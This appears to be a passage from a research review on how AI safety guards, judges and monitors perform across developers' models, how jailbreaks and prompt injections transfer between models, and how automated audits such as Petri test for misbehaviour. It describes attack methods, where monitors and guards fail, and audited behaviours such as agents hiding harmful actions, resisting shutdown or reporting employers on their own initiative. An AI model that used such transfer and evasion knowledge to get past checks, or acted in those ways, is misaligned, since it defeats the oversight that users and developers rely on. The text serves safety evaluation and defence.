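| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard did miss far more of the new attacks. But LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts in each set, since it missed nearly four in five harmful prompts in both sets. Granite's gap was small, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set.

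Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts but can't prove it. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, one of the new attacks is a message from a supposed vendor asking how to get access to a vendor database, and a guard that lets it through isn't clearly wrong. Two of the guards sometimes answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses.

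### New formats and policies

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) shows that guards can judge the same answer differently when the format of the request changes. Many chatbots retrieve documents and add them to the user's request before answering. The researchers ran five guards on the same answers with and without five Wikipedia passages in the request. The passages changed 8.4% of the verdicts on average. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand, and 64% went from right to wrong.

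A transcript from an agent differs much more from an ordinary chat. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tested guards on agent transcripts (ATBench) and on two benchmarks that supply their own safety rules (PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench). They measured F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged cases that are truly unsafe, with recall R, the share of unsafe cases that the guard flags:

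F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Guard | Built for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and answers | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Prompts and answers | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| AgentDoG 4B | Agent transcripts | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | Policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard | User-defined policies | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
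| UniGuard 0.6B | Several formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | General use | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | General use | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

The guards built to check prompts and answers failed almost completely on agent transcripts. PolicyGuard performed best on its own kind of task but worst on ATBench.

UniGuard suggests that much of this failure can be fixed. Pham and colleagues started with a small Qwen3Guard model and 1,000 labelled safety cases from public datasets. They rewrote each case in several forms, including a conversation, a log of one agent's tool calls and a log of several agents working together. They then trained the guard to represent different forms of the same case similarly. The average F1 on the three benchmarks rose by 45 points, while performance on ordinary prompts and answers barely changed. Without the training that aligns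 the forms, the average was 20.5 points lower. A laboratory could do the same by rewriting its own labelled cases in the format of a rival's agent.

However, F1 scores in the sixties are low, since a guard that flagged everything would score 67 on a test set that is half unsafe. The benchmarks differ from the training data in both topic and format, so the low scores don't measure the effect of format alone.

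### A new model writing the answers

Researchers could isolate the effect of the responding model by giving several models the same requests, having people label all the answers, and running the same guard on them. A study by She and colleagues did most of this. It collected answers to 6,795 harmful requests from eight models, leaving out requests that were too long for a particular model, and measured separately for each model how often adding Wikipedia passages changed a guard's verdict. Answers from Google's Gemma-7B produced the fewest changes for Llama Guard 2 and 4, but the most when GPT-oss-20B was the guard. So the responding model's effect on the stability of verdicts depends on the guard. The experiment didn't measure whether those verdicts were correct, and a stable verdict can still be wrong.

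Liu and colleagues ran nine guards on labeled answers that ten models gave under jailbreak attacks, and calculated F1 separately for each responding model. One version of NVIDIA's Aegis Guard scored between 31 and 89, depending on which model wrote the answers, while WildGuard scored between 80 and 95. Liu and colleagues suggest that training data explain the difference, since Aegis Guard was trained on one model's answers and WildGuard on several models'. That is plausible, but the original Llama Guard scored lowest on Llama 2 even though it was trained on answers by Llama models.

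Eight of the nine guards had their lowest score on Llama 2, which suggests another explanation. A model that usually resists attacks gives fewer harmful answers, which can lower every guard's F1 even if their catch and false-alarm rates stay the same. For example, a guard that catches 80% of harmful answers and flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 84 if half the answers are harmful. If only a tenth are, its F1 falls to 59 because false alarms make up a larger share of what it flags.

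*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) avoids this problem by testing guards on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each combination of model and attack. The researchers attacked four open-weight models with the same 100 harmful requests, using five methods, and collected human labels for 6,642 answers. When the attack was just the plain request, a classifier from the HarmBench project correctly classified 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the 27B Gemma model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

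These figures are much lower than the guard's accuracy on typical answers would be. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the plain refusals that any guard gets right. This selection also makes the comparison between models less certain, because that judge may make different mistakes on Llama and Gemma. The 13-point difference is good evidence that the responding model affects a guard's accuracy on difficult cases, but it isn't an estimate of how much accuracy a guard would lose in ordinary use.

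Judges that are only prompted have this problem too. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, people checked a GPT-based judge's verdicts on answers from five models, and their agreement with the judge was especially low for DeepSeek and Qwen3. When the researchers tried two newer judges on those two models, the measured attack success rates differed by about 30%.

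Errors that depend on the responding model can distort a comparison between a rival's model and the laboratory's own. The automated judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, passed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The benchmark's designers therefore advise against taking its absolute rates as precise, but they consider the judges stable enough to compare systems. If a share *p* of a model's answers is truly unsafe, the judges will report

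measured rate = 0.836*p* + 0.379(1 − *p*)

A model with 10% unsafe answers would have a measured rate of 42.5%, and one with 20% would have a measured rate of 47.0%, a difference of 4.5 points. Two models that both have 10% unsafe answers would differ by the same amount if the judges wrongly flagged 38% of one model's safe answers and 43% of the other's because of its style. A harmless difference in style would then look like a doubling of unsafe answers.

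### Do judges favour their own family?

When a laboratory uses a judge built on its own model to compare that model with a rival's, the judge may also favour familiar answers. This bias is hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at questions that the judge model had answered worse than another model. They showed the judge both answers and recorded the probability that it chose its own. They then replaced its answer with a similarly bad one from a third model and recorded the probability that the judge chose the replacement. The difference between the two probabilities measures self-preference, since the question is just as hard both times.

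Qwen2.5-72B, for example, gave its own wrong answers on a general knowledge test a 62% chance of winning. It gave other models' wrong answers about 43%, so only 19 percentage points could come from favouring itself. Controlling for how judges rated other models' wrong answers removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference across 37,448 comparisons. About half the combinations of judge and task no longer showed a significant effect, but larger Qwen models still favoured themselves on several tasks. GPT-4 gave its own inferior news summaries less support than other models' inferior ones.

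If models prefer text from their own family, that would matter even to a laboratory that never lets a model judge itself. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four model families judge each other's answers to 194 prompts in every combination, for 9,312 judgments in all. No model judged its own text. When a model judged its own family, the text came from a model of another size. They held the answers fixed and changed the judge, because comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mostly shows which family writes the best answers. The table shows the share of comparisons each family won, counting a tie as half a win.

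| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

After correction, Yi and Qwen show the same bias, although Yi had appeared unbiased and Qwen strongly biased on the uncorrected measure. The bias stayed almost the same after controls for answer quality, length and style, and after a control based on human judgments of 248 comparisons. Familiarity seems to explain much of this bias. The judges assigned each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they assigned to tokens from other families, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that a judge's self-preference depends on writing style and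 training data.

Other studies conflict on whether the bias is general. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no significant self-preference among ten judges after controlling for quality, although the judges varied a lot. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. The choice of measure can reverse the result. One judge, Terra, gave its own answers lower marks than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers because it marked the others more harshly.

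A bias of a few percentage points is therefore realistic for some judges and tasks, and would matter most when two models perform similarly. The order of the answers can have a bigger effect. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the order of two answers changed the winner 55.4% of the time, which is why they presented every pair in both orders. All these studies measure which answer a judge prefers, and a model that prefers familiar prose won't necessarily overlook a data leak when it is used as a monitor.

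In a study closer to monitoring, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026, *Self-Attribution Bias*) asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of actions such as code changes and emails. Each action appeared either in a new conversation, as something the user had supplied, or as the model's own earlier turn. The models often rated the same action more favourably when it appeared as their own turn. When they judged whether their own code was correct, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the code was in their previous turn and 0.89 when they wrote and rated it in a single turn. Simply telling a model that it had produced the action had little effect.

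The bias was weak or absent when another model had produced the action, so it should matter less to a laboratory that monitors a rival's model. But a laboratory that uses transcripts from other models to test a monitor for its own will overestimate how reliable self-monitoring is. Showing each action to the monitor in a new conversation avoids most of the problem.

### Monitoring by another developer's model

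Some researchers propose that developers monitor their agents with each other's models. The main argument is that models from different companies should have fewer blind spots in common. If two monitors each miss a share *m* of misbehaviour and their misses have a correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

If each monitor misses 20% of cases (*m* = 20%), both would miss 4% with independent errors and 12% with a correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of 1, the second monitor would add nothing. A monitor from another company is also less likely to recognise an agent's output as its own and judge it leniently, or to collude with a copy of itself if models ever become capable of that.

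Monitors built on the same company's models can still make somewhat different errors. Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that uses little compute in front of one that uses more, and sometimes got better results than with the second alone. They attribute this to uncorrelated errors, although both classifiers were built on Claude models. Monitors with different names can also make the same errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when three of the four judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining one usually was too. At least two of the four were built on Llama models, which may explain some of the overlap. Mistaken human labels could also explain some of it, because judges that answer correctly are counted as wrong when the label is mistaken.

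The argument against an outside monitor is that it lacks the developer's incident records, hidden reasoning traces and knowledge of the agent's tools. It may also be less capable than the agent it watches and fail to follow complicated work. The developer could pass on its knowledge in the monitor's instructions, but the developer would have to show confidential code and customer data to a competitor's model.

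The two monitors have different strengths, so using both makes more sense than replacing one with the other. But their false alarms add up, so two monitors that each flag a different 1% of harmless runs will together flag 2%. None of these studies measures how much adding a second company's monitor improves detection of labelled misbehaviour. A study could measure this well with the design of Awuni and colleagues, testing every combination of monitors and agents from several developers and using known incidents instead of preferences.

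### Prompted general models and specialised guards

General models have a clear advantage when the format or the rules are new. In the tests by Pham and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had an average F1 of 75 without special training. UniGuard, the highest-scoring specialised guard in their table, averaged 69, and the other guards averaged 66 or less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the other general model, averaged 67. Both general models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better. Specialised guards still scored higher when the test matched their training. AgentDoG beat GPT-5.2 by nearly 5 points on agent transcripts, and PolicyGuard beat it by 6 on PolicyGuardBench.

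*AutoMonitor-Bench* suggests the same for misbehaviour monitoring. Monitors that missed less misbehaviour generally raised more false alarms, and commercial models were overrepresented among those that best balanced the two. Many open-weight models either missed a lot or flagged too much. The earlier study of lie detectors also found that a large prompted model was nearly perfect on new kinds of lie that fine-tuned detectors failed to catch.

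The advantage isn't universal, and these results don't show that general models handle text from an unfamiliar model better. Pham and colleagues varied formats and policies, not the responding models, and the GPT-based judge in *MultiBreak* had particular trouble with DeepSeek and Qwen3. Size and general ability don't guarantee stability either. In a study by She and colleagues, two GPT-oss models given the same instructions as Llama Guard were more stable than the Llama Guards at judging requests, but the smaller one was the least stable of all five guards at judging answers.

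Cost is the main reason to keep specialised guards. UniGuard has 0.6 billion parameters and can check every message cheaply, while a frontier model reading every transcript could cost as much as the agent. Cunningham and colleagues reduced costs more than tenfold, with little loss of accuracy, by sending only suspicious prompts to the expensive classifier. In this arrangement, the large model checks only what the cheap guard flags, so if the style or format of a rival's model makes the guard miss something, the large model can't catch it. A laboratory could reduce this risk by also sending the large model a random sample of the text the guard doesn't flag.

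## Attacks found on one model and tried on another

A laboratory can send an attack that worked on its own model to any other model. If the attack works there too, it has transferred. The laboratory can replay stored attacks or let its attack generator search again on the new model. The two tests can lead to very different conclusions about the same model.

### Measuring transfer

A model can refuse a prompt nine times and comply the tenth, so one reply per attack isn't enough. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, sampled ten replies to each attack. A judge model scored every reply from 0, for a refusal or an irrelevant answer, to 1, for a fully helpful answer to the harmful request. They summarised the ten scores in two ways:

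strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀

Suppose one attack scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times, while another scores 0.6 every time. The first has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9, and the second has 0.6 for both. Both pass Angell and colleagues' success threshold of 0.5, but the first attack rarely works. Success better measures what a persistent attacker could get out of a model, while strength measures how reliably an attack disables the safeguards.

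Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges greatly overestimate how well jailbreaks transfer, because they often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful. The study used a judge that also checks whether the answer is useful for the harmful purpose.

Researchers also need to know how often the target complies with the plain request, since an attack isn't responsible for an answer that the model would have given anyway. In *VERA*, Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained an attack generator on several older models and reused its outputs on others. The table shows some of the success rates, along with the compliance rates for plain requests.

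| Attacks found on | Tried on Llama-2-7B | Tried on Llama-2-13B | Tried on Vicuna-7B | Tried on Orca-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | – | 39.5% | 62.8% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 11.9% | – | 56.0% | 38.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.3% | 6.3% | 78.9% | 62.5% |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.8% | 45.6% |
| None (plain request) | 0.8% | 2.8% | 24.3% | 39.0% |

The attacks from Llama-2-7B worked on Orca-2 slightly less often than plain requests did, so the 34.9% rate is not evidence that these attacks transferred. On Vicuna, they clearly worked more often than plain requests. The comparison is rough because the plain requests cover all 400 harmful behaviours in the benchmark, while the transfer rates appear to cover only those for which the attack had worked on the source model. For Llama-2-7B, that is about 43 behaviours, which may be the easiest to elicit.

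### Do similar models share weaknesses?

Angell and colleagues ran the largest test of whether transfer can be predicted. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their attacks came from a public benchmark that applies 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 adversarial inputs. Each model replied to each input ten times, so the judge had to score about two million replies.

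For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how well an attack's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target, expressed as an AUROC and averaged over both directions. They measured the models' similarity on 10,000 harmless instructions, using nearest-neighbour overlap as in the studies of shared geometry. Harmless text keeps the measure independent of safety training that affects only sensitive subjects.

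Attack transfer was never weak between highly similar models. It varied between dissimilar models, and attacks transferred between some dissimilar pairs about as well as between similar ones. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, so this result is based on 15 pairs.

The AUROC here can be high even when few attacks transfer. If only 1% of the inputs work on a target, the AUROC can still be 0.95, as long as those inputs were among the strongest on the source. A laboratory can therefore use the result to choose which attacks to try first, but not to estimate how many will work.

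The 20 models form 190 pairs, 57 of them within one family, so part of the trend could come from related models having both similar representations and similar weaknesses. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) separated same-family and cross-family pairs among 13 models and measured how often suffixes from GCG, a widely used automated attack, transferred from one model to another. Its main similarity measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same set of prompts and runs from 0 to 1.

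Within families, the rank correlation between similarity and transfer was +0.91. Between families it was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to share somewhat fewer attacks. Three other similarity measures gave the same pattern, with correlations of +0.57 to +0.74 within families and −0.30 to −0.69 between them. Wertheizer and colleagues tested only one type of attack, measured similarity on harmful prompts and left out some outlying models, so the negative correlation may not hold generally. Still, similarity isn't a reliable guide to whether a laboratory's attacks will work on a competitor's model, because the two models would come from different families.

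Predictions are more reliable when models share a base model. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained probes on a base model's activations to predict which jailbreaks would work on its fine-tuned versions. For versions of Llama-2-7B that the probes had not been trained on, the predictions were right about 75% of the time. A similar pattern appears in commercial models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyses a public attack competition on 22 frontier models, found similar weaknesses in models from the same company, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

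### Three explanations

Angell and colleagues think jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, and that different models share these flaws because they learn similar representations. If they're right, making two models more alike should make attacks transfer more often between them. When the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, the models' representations became more similar and attacks transferred better. This is evidence that similarity is a cause of transfer, but it isn't conclusive, because imitation also changes a model's style and behaviour, and the gains in transfer didn't closely follow the gains in similarity.

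Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* that many attacks fail to transfer because an automated search fits them too closely to the source model's parameters. On their account, the added text draws the source model's attention away from the harmful words, but a different model still attends to them and refuses. This explanation predicts that transfer can fail even between closely related models.

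To test this, they removed parts of the input one at a time and measured how much each removal changed how the model interpreted the request's intent. In their main example, a GCG suffix accounted for 63% of the total effect on Llama-2-7B but only 35% on Llama-2-13B. For an attack from PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite requests, the share fell from 67% on the 7B model to 43% on the 13B model. Rearranging the GCG suffix also reduced its share on Llama-2-7B, from 63% to 40%. These numbers illustrate the explanation well, but they come from a single harmful request.

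Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, focus on the refusal direction. This is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, and steering a model along it produces refusals. If **v** is this direction, **a** the activation for a harmful request and **a**′ the activation after someone adds a suffix, then the suffix's push is

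push = **a**·**v** − **a**′·**v**

They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models. Suffixes that pushed strongly away from the refusal direction transferred best, and attacks succeeded most easily on requests that only weakly activated that direction. Shifts in other directions mattered less and varied between models. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in whether a suffix for one worked on the other.

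Comparing the two directions of transfer helps distinguish these explanations. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen-2.5-3B than Qwen's did on Llama. Similarity between the models can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions, so their results would not show any such difference.

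The refusal explanation does predict the difference. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along the refusal direction is above 1, and a harmful request produces an activation of 5 in a robust model and 3 in a weaker one. An attack found on the robust model has to lower the activation by at least 4, which is more than enough for the weaker model. An attack found on the weaker model may lower it by only 2, and the same reduction would leave the robust model at 3, where it still refuses.

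This example assumes that a suffix pushes both models by about the same amount, which would be surprising if they had nothing in common. The refusal explanation can therefore account for transfer between models only when combined with some version of the shared-flaw explanation. Overfitting can explain why the push is often weaker on the second model. The *VERA* results for the two Llama-2 models fit this combination. Attacks on the 7B model, which was harder for *VERA* to break, worked on the 13B model 39.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% in the other direction. Most attacks failed to transfer in each direction, even though the models are closely related.

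Wertheizer and colleagues report more evidence against overfitting. On Mistral-7B, GCG suffixes written for one harmful request worked on unrelated ones 51% of the time, and poorly optimised suffixes did about as well as highly optimised ones. This suggests that the suffixes weren't tied to particular requests, but they could still depend on Mistral's parameters, since all the tests used the same model.

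### Attacks from robust models

Attacks on frontier models also transfer better in one direction than the other. Participants in the competition behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* made 1.8 million attack attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. When the organisers replayed successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on robust models generally also worked on weaker ones. The organisers conclude that an attack's transfer rate is a useful indicator of its strength.

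They also built a benchmark of 4,700 successful attacks covering 44 kinds of forbidden behaviour. Models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours when given one attack for each, and most failed on nearly all of them when given ten. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. These models are now old, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist such attacks, so current models are unlikely to fail at similar rates.

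*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with 13 models from nine developers. Participants hid instructions in emails, files and web pages that an agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and concealed it from the user. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some general strategies worked on several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

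Competitions can exaggerate how easily attacks transfer. Dziemian and colleagues point out that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. An attack may then appear to work on many models because someone adjusted it for each one. Replaying exactly the same text on each model avoids this problem.

### Attack generators on models they were not trained on

An attack generator can remain useful on a new model even when all its old attacks fail, because it can search for new ones. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models, then replayed the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many of the attacks didn't transfer well. The generator had learned to look for each model's weaknesses and tailor its attacks to them.

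Training an attack generator against several models seems to be important for making its attacks work on other models. When OpenAI's researchers used only one defending model, the generator often settled on a narrow set of strategies. Keeping the defender fixed while the generator learned had a similar effect. The resulting generators were strong against the model they had trained on and weaker against others. A laboratory that trains a generator only on its latest model may therefore end up with one that works poorly on others.

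*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) measured how much of a learned attack strategy carries over from one model to another. A small network learns which combinations of topic and tactic to give to an attacker model. The researchers trained the network for 10,000 attempts on either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-70B, then used it unchanged on the other for 5,000 attempts. They tested one version that concentrated on what had worked before and another that explored more widely. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

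| Target | Version | Random choice | Trained on the target | Trained on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Concentrating | 25.2% | 56.7% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Exploring | 25.2% | 36.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | Concentrating | 8.8% | 45.0% | 25.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | Exploring | 8.8% | 15.5% | 18.4% |

The transferred strategies always beat random choice. They kept between 56% and 119% of the success rate of strategies trained on the target, but these percentages are probably too favourable, because the target-trained rates include attempts from early in training, while the transferred strategies were already fully trained. The biggest loss occurred when the concentrating version moved from the easier model to the harder one, which is the situation a laboratory would face if its competitor's model were more robust. The experiment covers only two open-weight models, both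 several generations old.

More recently, GPT-Red broke into an agent that the company Andon Labs built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals on the real system, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. It also attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, using different software from that in its training. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 made similar progress at first, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder tasks while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

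The software and tasks in these tests were new, but every target model Wallace and colleagues name is OpenAI's own, so their results don't show how well GPT-Red would do against Claude or Gemini. Other companies' models may have different weaknesses, and their services may not reveal the word probabilities that GPT-Red often used. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) also tests a trained attacker on unfamiliar problems, but there the attacker's goals are new.

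Outside companies have more reason to build generators that work on everyone's models. Gray Swan, the security company that ran both competitions, has a trained attacker called Shade, which developers have used to test frontier models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety tests of Beam, a new model from Reflection, that included Shade and Gray Swan's competition. Gray Swan had held six rounds of the competition by August 2026. Repeating it helps keep the attacks current, since developers receive the successful attacks on their own models and can train against them.

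### Successful and failed attacks

If an attack found on one developer's model makes another developer's model do something forbidden, it has exposed a real weakness in the second model. This assumes that the output was judged correctly and that the model would have refused the same request without the attack. Ordinary users may still be unable to exploit the weakness if the second developer runs a separate filter in front of the model.

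A failed attack says much less. Let *p* be the laboratory's initial estimate of the chance that the rival's model has a serious weakness, and let *t* be the chance that its collection of attacks would expose such a weakness. If every attack fails, the chance that the weakness exists is

*p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*)

Suppose the probability that the other model is vulnerable is *p* = 90%, and the probability that the attacks would work on a vulnerable model is *t* = 30%. If the attacks fail, the probability that the model is vulnerable falls only to 86%. With *t* = 95%, it falls to 31%. Failed attacks are therefore informative only if the laboratory has good reason to think they would have worked on a vulnerable model. Their success on the laboratory's own model isn't a good reason, because the laboratory selected them for working there.

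Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models. An evaluator who tested the closed models with only these attacks would have found no weaknesses, although participants had successfully attacked all of them. The organisers chose these 95 because they didn't transfer, so they don't show how often attacks fail to transfer.

OpenAI replayed a set of human attacks from the same competition on GPT-5.6, a newer model, and it resisted all of them (one apparent success was a grading error). But on attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had held out because they were especially difficult or different from the training data, it resisted only between about 50% and 89%. Some of the remaining failures may be labelling errors. Even so, the replayed attacks alone would have made the model look much safer than it was. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025)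 makes the general point that defences which withstand fixed attacks can still fail against an attacker who adapts to them.

The same problem can distort comparisons between companies. Attacks that a laboratory found on its own model will usually make that model look worse than a rival's, because nobody has searched for the rival's weaknesses. If the laboratory then trains its model to resist these attacks, its model can look better instead. GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so a comparison based on GPT-Red's attacks could favour it over another company's model that was not trained on them. A fairer test would have several attackers search each model separately, with the same number of attempts, and would include some attackers that neither company has used in training.

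### Using transfer for defence

If attacks on large models often work on small ones, a company can try suspicious prompts on a small model first. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, tested this with models of about 130 million parameters. The small model writes 20 draft answers to each prompt, and a guard classifier checks them. If the classifier flags more than 15% of the drafts, the system refuses the prompt without running the large model. The quality of the drafts doesn't matter because users never see them.

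The system can catch an attack even if the small model writes harmful drafts only some of the time. It refuses a prompt when at least four of 20 drafts are flagged. Suppose an attack produces a harmful draft 20% of the time and an innocent prompt does so 1% of the time. If the drafts were independent, the system would refuse 59% of such attacks and about 0.004% of such innocent prompts. In the experiments, ordinary prompts almost never led to harmful drafts, while the attacks led to anywhere from none to many.

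Cai and colleagues compared the system with the same guard reading only the prompt. The better version reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4%, with a 57% reduction for GCG but only 8% for AutoDAN, another automated attack. Both systems handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly. Screening took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while a guard that waited for the large model's full answer could take more than 90 seconds.

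The large models came from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, and neither small model did. A laboratory could therefore put such a screen in front of another company's model, even a closed one. But the harmless test prompts were ordinary requests for help with writing and reasoning, so the 98% doesn't measure how the system would treat innocent questions about security or medicine. More seriously, the screen misses attacks that work only on the large model. Cai and colleagues think such attacks would be hard to create because the two models split text differently, but GPT-Red's tailored attacks suggest that a capable generator might create them.

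Wertheizer and colleagues tried to stop attacks from transferring. Their method, AnchorRep, uses LoRA fine-tuning to make the protected model's representations of harmful prompts less similar to those of a second, fixed model, called the anchor. The training also encourages the model to refuse harmful prompts and to behave as before on harmless ones. The training data contain 30 harmful prompts and several hundred harmless ones, but no attacks.

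One study tested five open-weight models with 2,000 GCG attacks found on 20 source models. After further training, attacks transferred from other models succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on each of the five, and never on two of them. Mistral-7B improved the most, with the success rate falling from 36% to about 1%. The models mostly lost little usefulness, although Vicuna's refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 12.8 percentage points on one benchmark.

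Wertheizer and colleagues attribute this protection to the change in representations, but one of their experiments casts doubt on that. When they trained Mistral without the part of the objective that pushes it away from the anchor, no transferred attack worked, even though its representations of harmful prompts were about twice as similar to the anchor's as in the recommended version. However, refusals of harmless requests rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 in the recommended version. The push away from the anchor may therefore do more to limit unnecessary refusals than to block attacks, and the success of AnchorRep is only weak evidence that similar representations cause transfer.

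The researchers also searched for five types of attack directly on the protected models. Success rates fell in 21 of the 25 combinations of attack and model and rose in none. But TAP, which rephrases requests, still worked on Llama-3-8B 42% of the time, compared with 50% before the training. Attacks that directly alter the model's numerical inputs succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models. Replaying only GCG attacks from other models would have revealed almost none of these weaknesses.

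## Automated audits run across several developers' models

An attack generator tries to make a model break a particular rule. Automated audits also look for misbehaviour that needs no attacker, such as an agent lying about its work or resisting shutdown. Like attack generators, audits only exchange text with the tested model, so a laboratory can run them on other developers' models.

### How an audit works

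In an automated audit, an auditor model plays the user and simulates the environment for the model being tested, called the target. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for running these audits, in October 2025. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, known as a seed instruction, and Petri runs the conversation.

Suppose the seed instruction describes an office assistant that discovers wrongdoing by its employer. The auditor writes a system prompt (the standing instructions the target reads first) that gives the target a job at an invented company. It makes up tools for opening files and sending email, then asks for a summary of some documents. When the target opens a file, the auditor writes the contents, including an incriminating memo deep in the notes. If the target emails a regulator, the auditor writes a confirmation,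 but no email is sent. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach, or write the opening words of the target's reply (prefilling). The judge scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and researchers read the most worrying transcripts.

Anthropic ran scenarios like this on seven models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest average score for whistleblowing, about 0.8, and GPT-5 the lowest, about 0.25. The scores depend on the instructions, and they dropped sharply when the system prompt no longer gave the model freedom to act independently. Some models reported employers for dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggests that they were partly following a familiar story.

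In Petri's first broad comparison, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models from several developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the lowest scores for misaligned behaviour, about 0.15, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o had some of the highest, at 0.42 to 0.44. Anthropic calls these results very provisional. It had previously used similar auditing agents to assess its own Claude 4 models.

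Petri explores many behaviours, while a companion tool measures how often one of them occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe its four stages. A model studies a description of the behaviour, writes scenarios that might bring it out, plays them through with the target, and scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is

elicitation rate = transcripts scoring 7 or more / all transcripts

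One automated audit tested 16 models from several developers for four behaviours: self-preservation, sabotage when instructed, encouragement of delusions, and favouritism towards themselves. It ran each model through three sets of 100 scenarios per behaviour, producing 19,200 transcripts.

### How much the auditor matters

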